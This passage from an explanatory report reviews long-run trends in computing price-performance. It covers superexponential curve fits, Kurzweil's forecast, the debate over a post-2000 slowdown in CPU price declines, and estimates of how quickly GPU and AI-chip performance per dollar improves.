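Here *y* is performance, *t* is the year, α and β set the level and pace of the trend, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(α + βt), which grows at a constant rate. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and faster if λ is negative, so the test for a constant rate is whether λ differs from zero.

The doubling time at any moment follows from the slope of log *y*:

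doubling time = 0.693 × [1 + λ(α + βt)] ÷ β

This is a straight line in *t* with a slope of 0.693λ. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doubling time was six years in 1900 and that λ is −0.072. It then falls by 0.05 years each year, to 3.5 years in 1950, one year in 2000 and zero in 2020, when the formula gives infinite performance.

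The resemblance between neighbouring errors matters because successive records share designs and manufacturing methods. If one record lies well above the trend, the next probably will too, and a regression that treats them as independent evidence overstates its own precision. Nagy and his co-authors therefore let the covariance between the errors at two dates fade with the time between them:

covariance = σ² × e^(−|t − t′| ÷ ρ)

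Each error has variance σ², and ρ sets how quickly the correlation between two errors falls as the time between them grows. If ρ is ten years, errors ten years apart have a correlation of 0.37, and errors 30 years apart have a correlation of 0.05. The researchers chose this form because it fitted better than three alternatives.

Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series. This is inconsistent with a constant exponential and favours doubling times that became shorter. The result holds for storage and communication as well as calculation, so it does not depend on a single unusual series. The six results are not independent, however, because the series come in three pairs, each measuring the same function with and without cost.

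Magee's group has continued to describe technical progress as exponential. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), a later study extended the work to 73 measures in 28 fields and again found exponential behaviour, at widely varying rates. The two findings can be reconciled, because an exponential can summarise a series well, especially a short one, even when a statistical test detects a bend over a century.

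#### What an infinite forecast means

With a negative λ, the fitted curve reaches infinity in the year −(α + 1/λ) ÷ β, a point called a finite-time singularity. The margins of error were too wide to give a meaningful date for any of the six series, and physical performance cannot become infinite anyway.

In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) treat the singularity as a sign that the trend must break before that date. They compare the trend with a curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Falling fertility slowed population growth long before then. On this view, a slowdown in computing after a century of acceleration would not be surprising, although the curve does not show when it should start or how severe it should be.

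In its longer paper, Nagy's group also proposes a possible reason for the shape. In its model, a record-breaking machine needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last of them is ready. If the advances are roughly independent, the arrival time follows an extreme-value distribution. The group then sets unit cost equal to −log *F(t)*, where *F(t)* is the probability that the machine has arrived by time *t*. Taking performance as the inverse of cost gives the power function above. A negative λ corresponds to a distribution with a latest possible arrival date. The paper has no separate evidence that inventions arrive in this way.

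### Three curves that the data could not separate

Rejecting a constant rate leaves open how the rate rose. Nagy's group compared the power function with two other curves:

- **A two-piece exponential** has one constant growth rate before a break and another after it. The fitting procedure chooses the year of the break.
- **A double exponential** has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

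*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* scores the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The double exponential and the power function each have five parameters, counting those for the errors, and the two-piece exponential has six. The two-piece exponential scored better than the power function in five of the six series, all except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the power function in four. According to the paper, these differences are too small for a clear ranking.

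The curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge only when extended into the future. The two-piece curve is also weak as a forecast because it assumes no further change of pace, and a history with one change gives no reason to expect that. Analysts may also read too much into the break. Nordhaus interpreted such breaks as technological revolutions, but Nagy's group did not interpret its own break years that way.

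A likelihood ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve a fit by more than chance, also favoured a two-piece fit over a single exponential in every series. The standard test exaggerates the evidence when the analyst chooses the break year to suit the data, but the case against a constant rate does not depend on this test, because the power function led to the same conclusion without a break.

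The choice of curve determines which historical rate AI chips should be compared with. If the rate rose once, around the middle of the century, a single postwar rate is a reasonable standard. If it rose continuously, the standard for a chip sold in 2020 should be even faster than the rate of the 1990s. Nordhaus's estimates of the postwar rate drift down until 1985 and then jump, a pattern that looks more like a series of bursts than any of the three curves.

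Later prices are a small test of the smooth curves. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) that the cost of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat. Memory-chip capacity per dollar had also begun to grow more slowly. At least in storage, then, the rate of improvement stopped rising soon after Nagy's group published.

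### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the double exponential before Nagy's group tested it. He explains it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Koh and Magee explain steady exponential growth with a similar argument, that each improvement builds on everything already known.

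Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing. If *W* is knowledge and these resources grow as e^(ct), the rate of change becomes

dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W

where *k* and *c* are constants. The growth rate of knowledge is now k × e^(ct), which rises exponentially. Kurzweil also considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date and rejected them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Nagy and colleagues object that this misreads such equations, which predict a change of regime and not an actual infinity.

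For calculations per second per $1,000, Kurzweil fits this formula to the 20th century:

S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11]

The exponent is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000, so a dollar bought about 250 trillion times as much computing in 2000 as in 1900. Differentiating the exponent gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. These are somewhat longer than the three, two and one years in Kurzweil's text.

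The fit does not support the proposed cause very well. In the formula, the growth rate of computing rises by a factor of 3.4 over the century. Under Kurzweil's equation, the resources devoted to computing should have grown by the same factor, or about 1.2 percent a year. The industry grew far more than that, from a small trade in adding machines to about a trillion dollars a year. Extra resources may well have accelerated progress, but much more weakly than the equation assumes.

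The formula also gave a forecast of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the trend had held until then and that GPU studies don't show it because they follow a single technology. But its own example, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, performed 21.5 trillion operations per second and cost $270, which is 8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. That is about 125 times below the forecast, and equal to the level Kurzweil's formula gives for 2016. On a chart that spans 21 orders of magnitude, a gap this size takes up only a tenth of the height and is easy to overlook.

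The size of the miss depends on what counts as a calculation. According to a commenter on the post, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 reached 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second on its tensor cores. At a price of $1,600, it fell short by a factor of about 24. But most of the machines in Kurzweil's chart did not gain speed by using such short numbers, so the 32-bit comparison is probably fairer.

Another commenter, a former chip designer, used a Wikipedia list of cheap hardware to estimate that successive hundredfold gains took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years to 2023. That would mean the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years, whereas a double exponential requires it to shorten. This evidence is rough, since AI Impacts examined the list in 2015 and judged it dubious.

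### How far the long series confirm one another

Several other authors found similar long-run growth, but many of them used the same data, mainly from Moravec's list of machines. According to AI Impacts, that list supplied much of the data in Nordhaus's 2001 study and most of the data in Koh and Magee's. Nagy's group used Koh and Magee's data, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended the same series to 2014. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the source list for Kurzweil's chart, also includes Moravec's list and his book *Mind Children*. If Moravec misjudged a machine of 1910, the mistake could appear in all of these studies.

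Sandberg and Bostrom's figures come from the McCallum dataset, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's list. Their study is therefore the best available cross-check for the postwar period, though its data overlap with Nordhaus's. AI Impacts suspects that even the more independent datasets go back to similar sources.

| Series | Period | Years per tenfold gain | Annual growth | Doubling time |
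|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, MIPS per dollar | 1892–1940 | 20 | 12% | 6.0 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, MIPS per dollar | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 56% | 1.6 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, MIPS per dollar | 2000–2014 | 4.0 | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 5.6 | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 7.7 | 35% | 2.3 years |

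For instructions per second, Sandberg and Bostrom's average postwar growth rate is close to Nordhaus's. After the slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s, growth in their series accelerated to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years, or a doubling in just over a year. Their data therefore fit Nordhaus's uneven pattern better than a smooth rise.

The floating-point series is more relevant to AI chips and shows much slower improvement than the instruction series. It uses LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves systems of linear equations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time to a tenfold gain is 6.5 to 9.2 years for floating-point operations and 5.3 to 5.9 years for instructions. Comparing the FLOP/s of GPUs with the MIPS of older computers will therefore make GPUs look worse than using FLOP/s for both.

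The sources disagree most about the years before 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series rises by a factor of about 250 between 1892 and 1940, while Nordhaus finds no reliable improvement in cost. Moravec's thousandfold gain in speed from 1900 to 1940 implies a doubling every four years. These datasets include many of the same machines, so much of the disagreement probably comes from method, such as Nordhaus's inclusion of the operator's wage. Every estimate for this period still shows slower improvement than the postwar averages for MIPS per dollar.

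### What counts as the historical rate

Muehlhauser and Rieber's series doubles every 2.2 years on average from 1892 to 2014, and Koh and Magee's constant rate for 1890 to 2004 gives the same figure. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, the doubling time was nearly three times this average before 1940 and more than a quarter shorter than it afterwards. The average also depends on where the data begin, because each additional decade of adding machines lengthens the average doubling time without changing the rate for electronic computers.

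Epoch AI's 2022 estimate for GPUs is a doubling every 2.46 years. That is slightly slower than the century-wide average, much faster than the rate before 1940, and about half the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000.

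## What happened to the price of ordinary processor computing after 2000?

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, the year Epoch AI's GPU data begin, so it cannot show how the price of computing on ordinary processors changed while GPUs improved. Coyle and Hampton cover most of the missing years by applying his approach to CPUs from 2000 to 2022. They find that computing on CPUs kept getting cheaper, but much more slowly than before.

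### How Coyle and Hampton extended the series

Coyle and Hampton measure performance with scores from the 2000, 2006 and 2017 editions of the SPEC benchmarks. Each edition scores computers against its own reference machine, so they link the editions through computers that appear in more than one. For example, a Cisco server scored 9.86 on a 2017 integer test and 83 on the 2006 version, so they multiply every 2017 score on that test by 83 ÷ 9.86, or about 8.4. This method assumes that the ratio between two computers' scores is the same on both editions, even though the programs in the tests changed.

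SPEC publishes a speed score and a rate score for both integer and floating-point tests. Integer tests use whole numbers, in tasks such as file compression and chess, and floating-point tests cover work such as weather forecasting. The speed score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and the rate score measures how many copies of a task it completes in a given time. The difference between speed and rate scores grew in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers began to put several cores on a chip. Extra cores help a computer do many tasks at once but often do little to speed up a single task.

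The prices come from two hardware websites and from archived copies of a price list kept by PassMark, a benchmarking company. Coyle and Hampton convert them to 2021 dollars and apply Nordhaus's yearly capital charge. For a computer with several processors, they multiply the price of one processor by the number in the computer, which probably overstates the cost. They found prices for only 204 to 299 processors per test, compared with thousands of performance scores. SPEC's results also overrepresent servers and underrepresent home computers.

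Like Nordhaus, they fit a spline to the logarithm of cost. They let its slope change in 2005, because Dennard scaling had ended around 2004, and again in 2015. They chose 2015 mainly to space the breaks evenly, so that date is an assumption rather than a finding.

### The slowdown on four benchmarks

The table converts Coyle and Hampton's base-10 logarithmic rates into annual percentage growth in performance per dollar, with their original figures in brackets. For example, their 25.4 percent for the integer rate test before 2005 becomes 80 percent, because 10^0.254 is 1.80.

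| SPEC test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 80% (25.4) | 29% (10.9) | 12% (5.1) |
| Integer, speed | 29% (11.0) | 15% (6.2) | 6% (2.4) |
| Floating-point, rate | 82% (26.0) | 27% (10.4) | 10% (4.2) |
| Floating-point, speed | 43% (15.5) | 21% (8.3) | −13% (−6.1) |
| Average | 57% (19.5) | 23% (9.0) | 3% (1.4) |
| Doubling time of the average | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

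Over the whole period, these growth rates compound to a gain of 400 to 500 times on the rate tests but only 15 to 22 times on the speed tests. The new processors helped buyers with many independent tasks far more than buyers who wanted a single task done sooner.

The 21-year doubling time is largely due to the floating-point speed test, on which the cost of computing rose about 15 percent a year after 2015. On the other three tests, performance per dollar grew about 9 percent a year on average, doubling in just under eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for computers suited to floating-point work, including AI, raised prices, and that supply disruptions after 2020 raised them further. Their treatment of computers with several processors may also contribute, because a second processor doubles the price in their calculation but may add little to the speed of one task.

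Price changes also seem to explain much of the earlier slowdown. In the larger sample, which includes processors without price data, performance on the integer rate test grew 32 percent a year before 2005 and about 42 percent a year in the following decade. But growth in performance per dollar on the same test slowed from 80 to 29 percent a year. If the priced processors resemble the rest, their prices must have fallen quickly before 2005 and risen afterwards.

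#### When the slowdown began

The working paper's abstract dates the start of the slowdown to the mid-2010s and no earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own regression, which shows a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four tests. The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates the slowdown from 2010 instead, and Hampton (2023) also describes a slight slowdown around 2010.

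Some of the confusion comes from the choice of breaks. In an appendix, Coyle and Hampton repeat the analysis with breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017. Average performance per dollar then grows 41 percent a year up to 2006 and 33 percent a year from 2006 to 2013. It stalls from 2013 to 2017, when the estimate of −4 percent a year is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and then grows 16 percent a year to 2022. In this version, the 3 percent average since 2015 combines a stall with a partial recovery, and the most recent doubling time is a little under five years. These breaks fit all four tests slightly better, although adding a break always improves the fit somewhat.

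The assumed interest rate matters less. If it falls from 10 to 3 percent over the period instead of staying at 10, growth after 2015 is 5 percent a year rather than 3.

### Adding GPUs to the index

Coyle and Hampton ran a similar regression on Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, using 32-bit performance and a single break in 2015. Their results imply that GPU performance per dollar grew about 39 percent a year before 2015 and 21 percent afterwards. These percentages are converted from the regression's rates of decline in the cost of computing, which are 14.2 and 8.1 hundredths of a logarithmic unit per year. Coyle and Hampton do not state the base of the logarithm, but it has to be 10. Natural logarithms would give doubling times of 4.9 and 8.5 years, both much longer than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.46 years from the same data. Base 10 gives 2.1 and 3.7 years, which lie on either side of that estimate.

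GPUs slowed too, but they still improved much faster than CPUs after 2015. This lead also depends on which years are used to divide the periods. With the alternative dates, GPUs improved 32 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, while CPUs stalled, and 15 percent a year from 2017 to 2022, about the same as CPUs.

A combined price index needs the share of computing done on each kind of chip. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this, so they tried three assumptions. In two of them, GPUs do 1 percent of computing in 2006 and their share grows by either 10 or 30 percent a year. The third uses the trend in GPUs' share of performance in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

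| Assumption | GPU share at the end | Growth in performance per dollar, 2005–2015 | Growth, 2015–2022 | Doubling time, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 0% | 23% | 3% | 21 years |
| GPU share grows 10% a year | 5% | 23% | 4% | 16 years |
| Top500 shares | 45% | 26% | 15% | 5.1 years |
| GPU share grows 30% a year | 50% | 23% | 21% | 3.6 years |
| GPUs only | 100% | 39% (from 2006) | 21% | 3.7 years |

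The assumption hardly matters before 2015 because GPUs have a small weight, but it determines the answer after that. In the scenario with 30 percent growth, the combined index improves slightly faster than GPUs alone, which an average with fixed weights could not do. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from the assumed move of work from CPUs to GPUs, not from either chip getting cheaper.

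These indexes show how fast computing in general became cheaper. The CPU figures are a better baseline for AI chips, because the indexes include GPUs, which would then be compared partly with themselves.

Rental prices followed a similar path. Coyle and Hampton extended an index of what Amazon charges in the UK for two common types of cloud server, adjusted for inflation and performance. The index fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

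### Did Intel's price lists exaggerate the slowdown?

Economists had already argued for years about whether processor prices had really stopped falling quickly. The argument began with the BLS producer price index for microprocessors. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calculates that this index fell about 50 percent a year from 1995 to the end of 2004, 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2007, 11 percent a year from then to 2011, and 3 percent a year up to early 2015. In performance per dollar, that is a drop from 100 percent annual growth to 3 percent. (Coyle and Hampton compare their results with a different official index, for miscellaneous semiconductor devices, which fell slowly throughout.)

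Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that most of the slowdown was an artefact of how Intel, the dominant manufacturer, set its list prices. They believe BLS used a matched-model index, which compares the price of the same chip at two dates and averages the changes. This works well if old chips become cheaper when better ones arrive. Intel cut list prices within a year of introduction for every desktop chip from 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012.

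Suppose a chip costs $300, and a year later Intel introduces one twice as fast at the same price. If Intel also cuts the old chip's price to $150, a matched-model index records a 50 percent fall. If Intel leaves the old price alone, the index records no change, even though a buyer can now get twice the speed for $300.

Byrne and his co-authors could not tell why Intel's pricing changed, because Intel does not publish what its customers pay for each chip. Intel may have stopped reducing its prices, or it may have given large customers private discounts that grew as a chip aged.

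#### An index based on performance

To avoid the problem, Byrne and colleagues estimated hedonic regressions for each pair of neighbouring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient *d* measures the change in log price at constant performance. For 2009 to 2010 it was −0.438, a fall in price of about 35 percent. The data covered 177 Intel desktop chips with SPEC scores and included only list prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale, because later prices were doubtful.

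They also ran the regression with all list prices, and with technical characteristics such as clock speed, memory and number of cores in place of SPEC scores.

| Index | Annual price fall, 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 | Equivalent growth in performance per dollar, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% | 72% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% | 37% |
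| Technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% | 6% |

Their preferred index, in the first row, shows no slowdown. But its average annual fall over the last four years depends heavily on a drop of about 64 percent between 2010 and 2011. In the other three years the index fell by an average of about 32 percent, and in the last of those years by only 22 percent.

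#### Flamm's case for a real slowdown

Flamm used the same Intel price lists but reached the opposite conclusion. He compared 162 pairs of successive lists from 1996 to 2014 and controlled for many characteristics, including clock speed, cores, memory bandwidth, power use and architecture (the chip's basic design). In his index, quality-adjusted prices fell 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, then 10 percent a year to January 2006, 35 percent a year to January 2009, 13 percent a year to November 2010 and 3.5 percent a year to July 2014.

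The main disagreement is over how to measure quality. Byrne and colleagues find that the same early prices fell 42 percent a year after 2009 when they measure quality by SPEC scores, but 14 percent when they use technical characteristics.

Flamm argues that a SPEC score may reflect what a chip is worth to its user, but not everything that affects the cost of making it. Two chips with the same score can have different amounts of memory and numbers of cores, and so cost different amounts to produce. He gives the example of an imaginary market in which the true quality-adjusted price falls by $10, but a regression that controls only for speed estimates a fall of $75.

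A 2017 study by Sawyer and So tested this on real chips. Flamm reports that they reproduced the rapid declines after 2009 using only early prices and SPEC scores. When they added technical characteristics, statistical tests strongly supported including them, and the estimated declines became much smaller. They also noted that Intel usually sells most units of a chip after its first four quarters, so an index of early prices gives a lot of weight to chips few customers have bought yet.

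Byrne and colleagues reasonably reply that their regression on technical characteristics implies no improvement in chip quality between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising. The regression's quality estimate closely follows clock speed, which had stalled years earlier while Intel found other ways to improve performance.

Flamm's controls for architecture solve part of this problem, since architecture and a few other characteristics predict about 99 percent of the variation in SPEC scores. But they create another problem, because when a new architecture first appears on a price list, its control absorbs any improvement in value it brings. The index then measures price changes within each architecture. If Intel doesn't change the prices of existing processors, the index will show little decline, for much the same reason as a matched-model index.

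Neither method matches the measure in GPU studies, which divide performance by price. A hedonic index uses price data to estimate how much a gain in performance is worth. In Byrne and colleagues' regressions for 2000 to 2003, price rose roughly in proportion to the SPEC score. From 2007 to 2012, it rose with about the 2.6th power of the score, so a chip with 10 percent more performance cost 28 percent more. The index therefore treated the same gain in speed as more than twice as large a gain in quality in the later years, which helped to keep it falling at its earlier pace.

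Their other figures allow a rough estimate of growth in performance per dollar. SPEC performance on the rate measure grew 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, and the average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. Together these imply that performance per dollar grew about 45 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. From 2000 to 2004, performance grew 41 percent a year, which gives about 58 percent with the same price trend. This suggests a real but moderate slowdown in desktop chips, much smaller than the official index shows.

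#### Testing for hidden discounts

Flamm also checked whether private discounts had made list prices misleading by comparing Intel's list prices with online retail prices for 163 desktop chips between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had begun to discount older chips privately after 2006, and retailers had passed the savings on, retail prices should have fallen further below list prices as chips aged, but he found no such change.

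The test is weaker for the largest customers. Byrne and his co-authors note that Intel could have charged small buyers the list price and given computer manufacturers discounts, and they cite a report that its rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. Flamm answers that the markets are connected, because manufacturers resell surplus chips to distributors and retailers. His retail data also end in 2010, just as changes to existing list prices became rare.

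#### Evidence that does not depend on Intel's prices

Measurements of performance alone avoid the dispute about prices, and all of them show a slowdown. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai finds that microprocessor performance grew 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000, and 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. In Flamm's figures for Intel desktop chips, integer speed grew 58 percent a year in the late 1990s, 33 percent in the early 2000s, and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Even in Byrne and colleagues' scores, growth slowed from 60 percent a year in the 1990s to 29 percent after 2004.

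Memory chip prices also stopped falling as fast, which Intel's list pricing cannot explain. Flamm reports that the Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2 percent a year to the end of 2016. For flash memory, the annual fall roughly halved, from 27 to 13 percent.

Coyle and Hampton's results also suggest a slowdown. They use SPEC scores, the measure Byrne and colleagues prefer, and mostly avoid stale list prices by matching processors to prices at or near release. They still find growth of only 23 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, although their sample of server processors is small.

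#### Where the dispute stands

Official statisticians have not settled on one approach. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel report in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* that the Federal Reserve adopted a hedonic microprocessor index for its industrial production statistics in March 2013. That index covered the years from 2006 and fell faster than the BLS index. BLS stopped publishing its index, the public series at the centre of the argument, in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data.

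In 2023, Byrne and two new co-authors published an index based on transistor counts. Coyle and Hampton report that it shows a smaller boom in the 1990s than official figures do, and a milder slowdown from the late 2000s. This supports the criticism of the official indexes, but not the claim that there was no slowdown. The size of the slowdown before 2014 remains disputed, and neither Flamm's Intel prices nor those that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used extend past that year.

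On balance, the evidence suggests that CPUs were improving more slowly by the early 2010s, before demand for AI chips surged in the 2020s. This slowdown makes GPUs compare more favorably. Epoch AI finds average growth of 33 percent a year for GPUs from 2006 to 2021. That is far below the pace of computers in the 1990s, but it equals the fastest four-test average that Coyle and Hampton find for CPUs after 2006 and exceeds all their estimates for CPUs after 2013.

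## How fast do GPUs and AI accelerators improve per dollar?

Published estimates of the doubling time for GPU price-performance range from about five years to less than a year and a half. The studies mostly agree on the chips' specifications but differ in which chips they include, which of a chip's circuits they count and which prices they use. Epoch AI's figure of 33 percent a year, which compares well with recent CPUs, is near the middle of the range.

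### Early estimates from the cheapest GPUs

In late 2017, AI Impacts checked whether the long-run fall in the price of computing was continuing. It focused on GPUs because they were much cheaper per FLOP/s than CPUs, supercomputers or rented cloud computers. It took peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia for NVIDIA and AMD cards and for Intel's Xeon Phi, a rival line of parallel processors. The best price-performance on the market was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year.

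As a check, AI Impacts also estimated the trend from measured speeds. It used archived copies of PassMark's list of GPUs with the best benchmark scores per dollar, and followed a card near the top because the cheapest entries looked like errors. On this measure, price-performance doubled every 3.7 years, or grew about 21 percent a year. This is close to the rate from peak speeds, which suggests that using peak speeds did not cause the slow result. Both rates were far below the tenfold gain every four years that AI Impacts had estimated for computing in general over the previous 25 years.

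The project's researchers warned of a bias in their own work. Their calculations had repeatedly given implausible results, and each time they had looked for the mistake. Any remaining errors therefore probably bias the results toward plausible answers.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, repeated the exercise with more data. It covered 32-bit arithmetic, 16-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit fused multiply-adds, which are the combined multiplications and additions that tensor cores perform. It also compared launch prices with later prices from shops and resellers, using 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs. Bergal preferred the later prices because some popular GPUs are old models that have become cheaper. She dropped the cheapest 5 percent of offers to exclude unusual bargains, then tracked the cheapest remaining offer.

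| Type of arithmetic | Years per tenfold gain, launch prices | Years per tenfold gain, later prices | Annual growth, later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 12.5 | 17 | 15% |
| 16-bit | 8 | 10 | 26% |
| 16-bit fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 67% |

The 32-bit figures start in 2007 for launch prices and 2011 for later prices. The 16-bit figures start in 2014 and 2015. All end in January 2020. Demand from cryptocurrency miners raised GPU prices in 2017, but this hardly affected the result. The 32-bit trend up to the end of 2016 was a tenfold gain in 16 years, compared with 17 years for the full period.

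The type of arithmetic made a much larger difference. Price-performance doubled in about five years for 32-bit arithmetic and in about 16 months for fused multiply-adds. AI Impacts suspected that the faster rate was partly temporary, because manufacturers were giving a growing share of each chip to 16-bit circuits. Epoch AI also counted only nine GPUs in the fused multiply-add trend, which it considered too few.

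Not all early estimates showed slow improvement. Epoch AI lists a 2018 estimate by the Median Group, a research group, that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or grew 59 percent a year. Epoch AI also says it found problems in the Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected, so the 1.5-year figure deserves little weight.

### Epoch AI's 470 graphics cards

Epoch AI's 2022 study used a much larger sample. It combined the Median Group's data on 223 GPUs with Sun and colleagues' 2019 data on 413 GPUs, then removed duplicates. It also dropped cards from before 2006 because they predated general-purpose computing on GPUs and their speeds were hard to verify. That left 470 cards from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021.

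The doubling time of 2.46 years comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.24 to 2.72 years, or annual growth of 29 to 36 percent. Every model counts once regardless of sales, so the line describes the average new graphics card.

The best GPUs improved more slowly than the average one, so the typical card was catching up. Epoch AI picked the GPU with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month, which gave 57 models, and found that performance per dollar at this frontier doubled every 2.95 years (interval 2.54 to 3.52), or grew 26 percent a year.

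This frontier is the closest match to what AI Impacts measured, which explains much of the gap between the two groups' estimates. In Epoch AI's data, the average card took 8.2 years to improve tenfold and the frontier took 9.8 years. The frontier took 12.5 years in AI Impacts' data on launch prices. The rest of the gap may be because AI Impacts could not find prices and speeds for many popular GPUs.

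Most of the 470 cards had little to do with AI. Epoch AI had compiled a list of 42 GPUs that researchers used, drawn from 75 papers on landmark machine learning models, and 26 of them were in the dataset. The price-performance of those 26 doubled every 2.07 years, which is growth of 40 percent a year. With so few cards, the interval is wide (1.54 to 3.13 years), and the difference from the full sample is not statistically significant.

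The faster rate may also reflect a change in what researchers bought. The older GPUs on the list had average price-performance for their time, while the newer ones were among the best, so the trend line rises faster than price-performance did across the market. For this reason, Epoch AI considered 2.5 years the more reliable estimate of hardware progress.

Missing prices do not appear to have distorted the result. Epoch AI had speeds for 1,848 GPUs, most of them without prices, and speed grew at almost the same rate in this full set as in the smaller sample with prices. In the smaller sample, speed doubled every 2.31 years, only slightly faster than speed per dollar, which implies that the average price of a new card rose by a little under 2 percent a year.

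Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit speeds made little difference in this study. For the 91 cards with both a price and a 16-bit speed, the doubling time was 2.3 years, with an interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years. However, the data excluded tensor cores, and AI Impacts had found its fastest growth in the operation that tensor cores perform.

### Estimates for AI chips alone

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered chips, including Google's TPUs, that developers used in notable AI experiments between 2010 and 2023. For the 33 chips with usable prices, 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, a gain of 39 percent a year. The 90 percent interval for the doubling time is 1.6 to 2.9 years, which covers nearly the whole range in dispute.

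For this study, Epoch AI used inflation-adjusted launch prices where it could. For chips that were not sold, such as Google's TPUs, it used Google Cloud's July 2023 rental price and assumed that 40 percent of it was profit. Chips that are several years old usually rent for less than they did when new, so the 2023 prices probably make older chips look like better value than they were at launch, which would lower the measured growth rate.

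AI chips delivered fewer 32-bit operations per dollar than ordinary graphics cards, but they improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI suggests they delivered fewer because a 32-bit measure leaves out the performance of the 16-bit circuits that AI buyers want, and because those buyers also pay for memory and fast links between chips.

A year later, Epoch AI published a lower figure in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). It reported that "leading AI chips" became around 30 percent more cost-effective each year, a doubling every 2.6 years.

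The price data that probably underlie this estimate cover more than the chip. Epoch AI divided the price of an NVIDIA DGX server, which holds eight GPUs, by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the server's processors, networking and casing. Including the server reduces measured growth only if the rest of the server rises in price faster than the GPUs do. Epoch AI also adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices, so its constant dollars differ from those in other studies.

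Our World in Data charts 32-bit price-performance for GPUs only, in 2024 dollars. The chart gives no growth rate, and it is not an independent check because it uses the same Epoch AI database.

### NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025

A narrower sample makes it possible to compare similar products over a long period. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They left out gaming and workstation cards because those include display features that have little to do with computing. They chose NVIDIA because it accounts for more than 90 percent of datacenter GPU sales.

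Del Sozzo and colleagues used the speed of each chip's fastest circuit for a given number format. For 16-bit numbers, they used 32-bit speed until 2016, when NVIDIA added 16-bit hardware, and tensor-core speed from 2017. For 32-bit numbers, they used tensor-core speed from 2020. They then fitted an exponential trend to peak speed per dollar of launch price.

| Number format | Annual growth per dollar | Doubling time |
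|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit, with sparsity support | 49.7% | 1.7 years |
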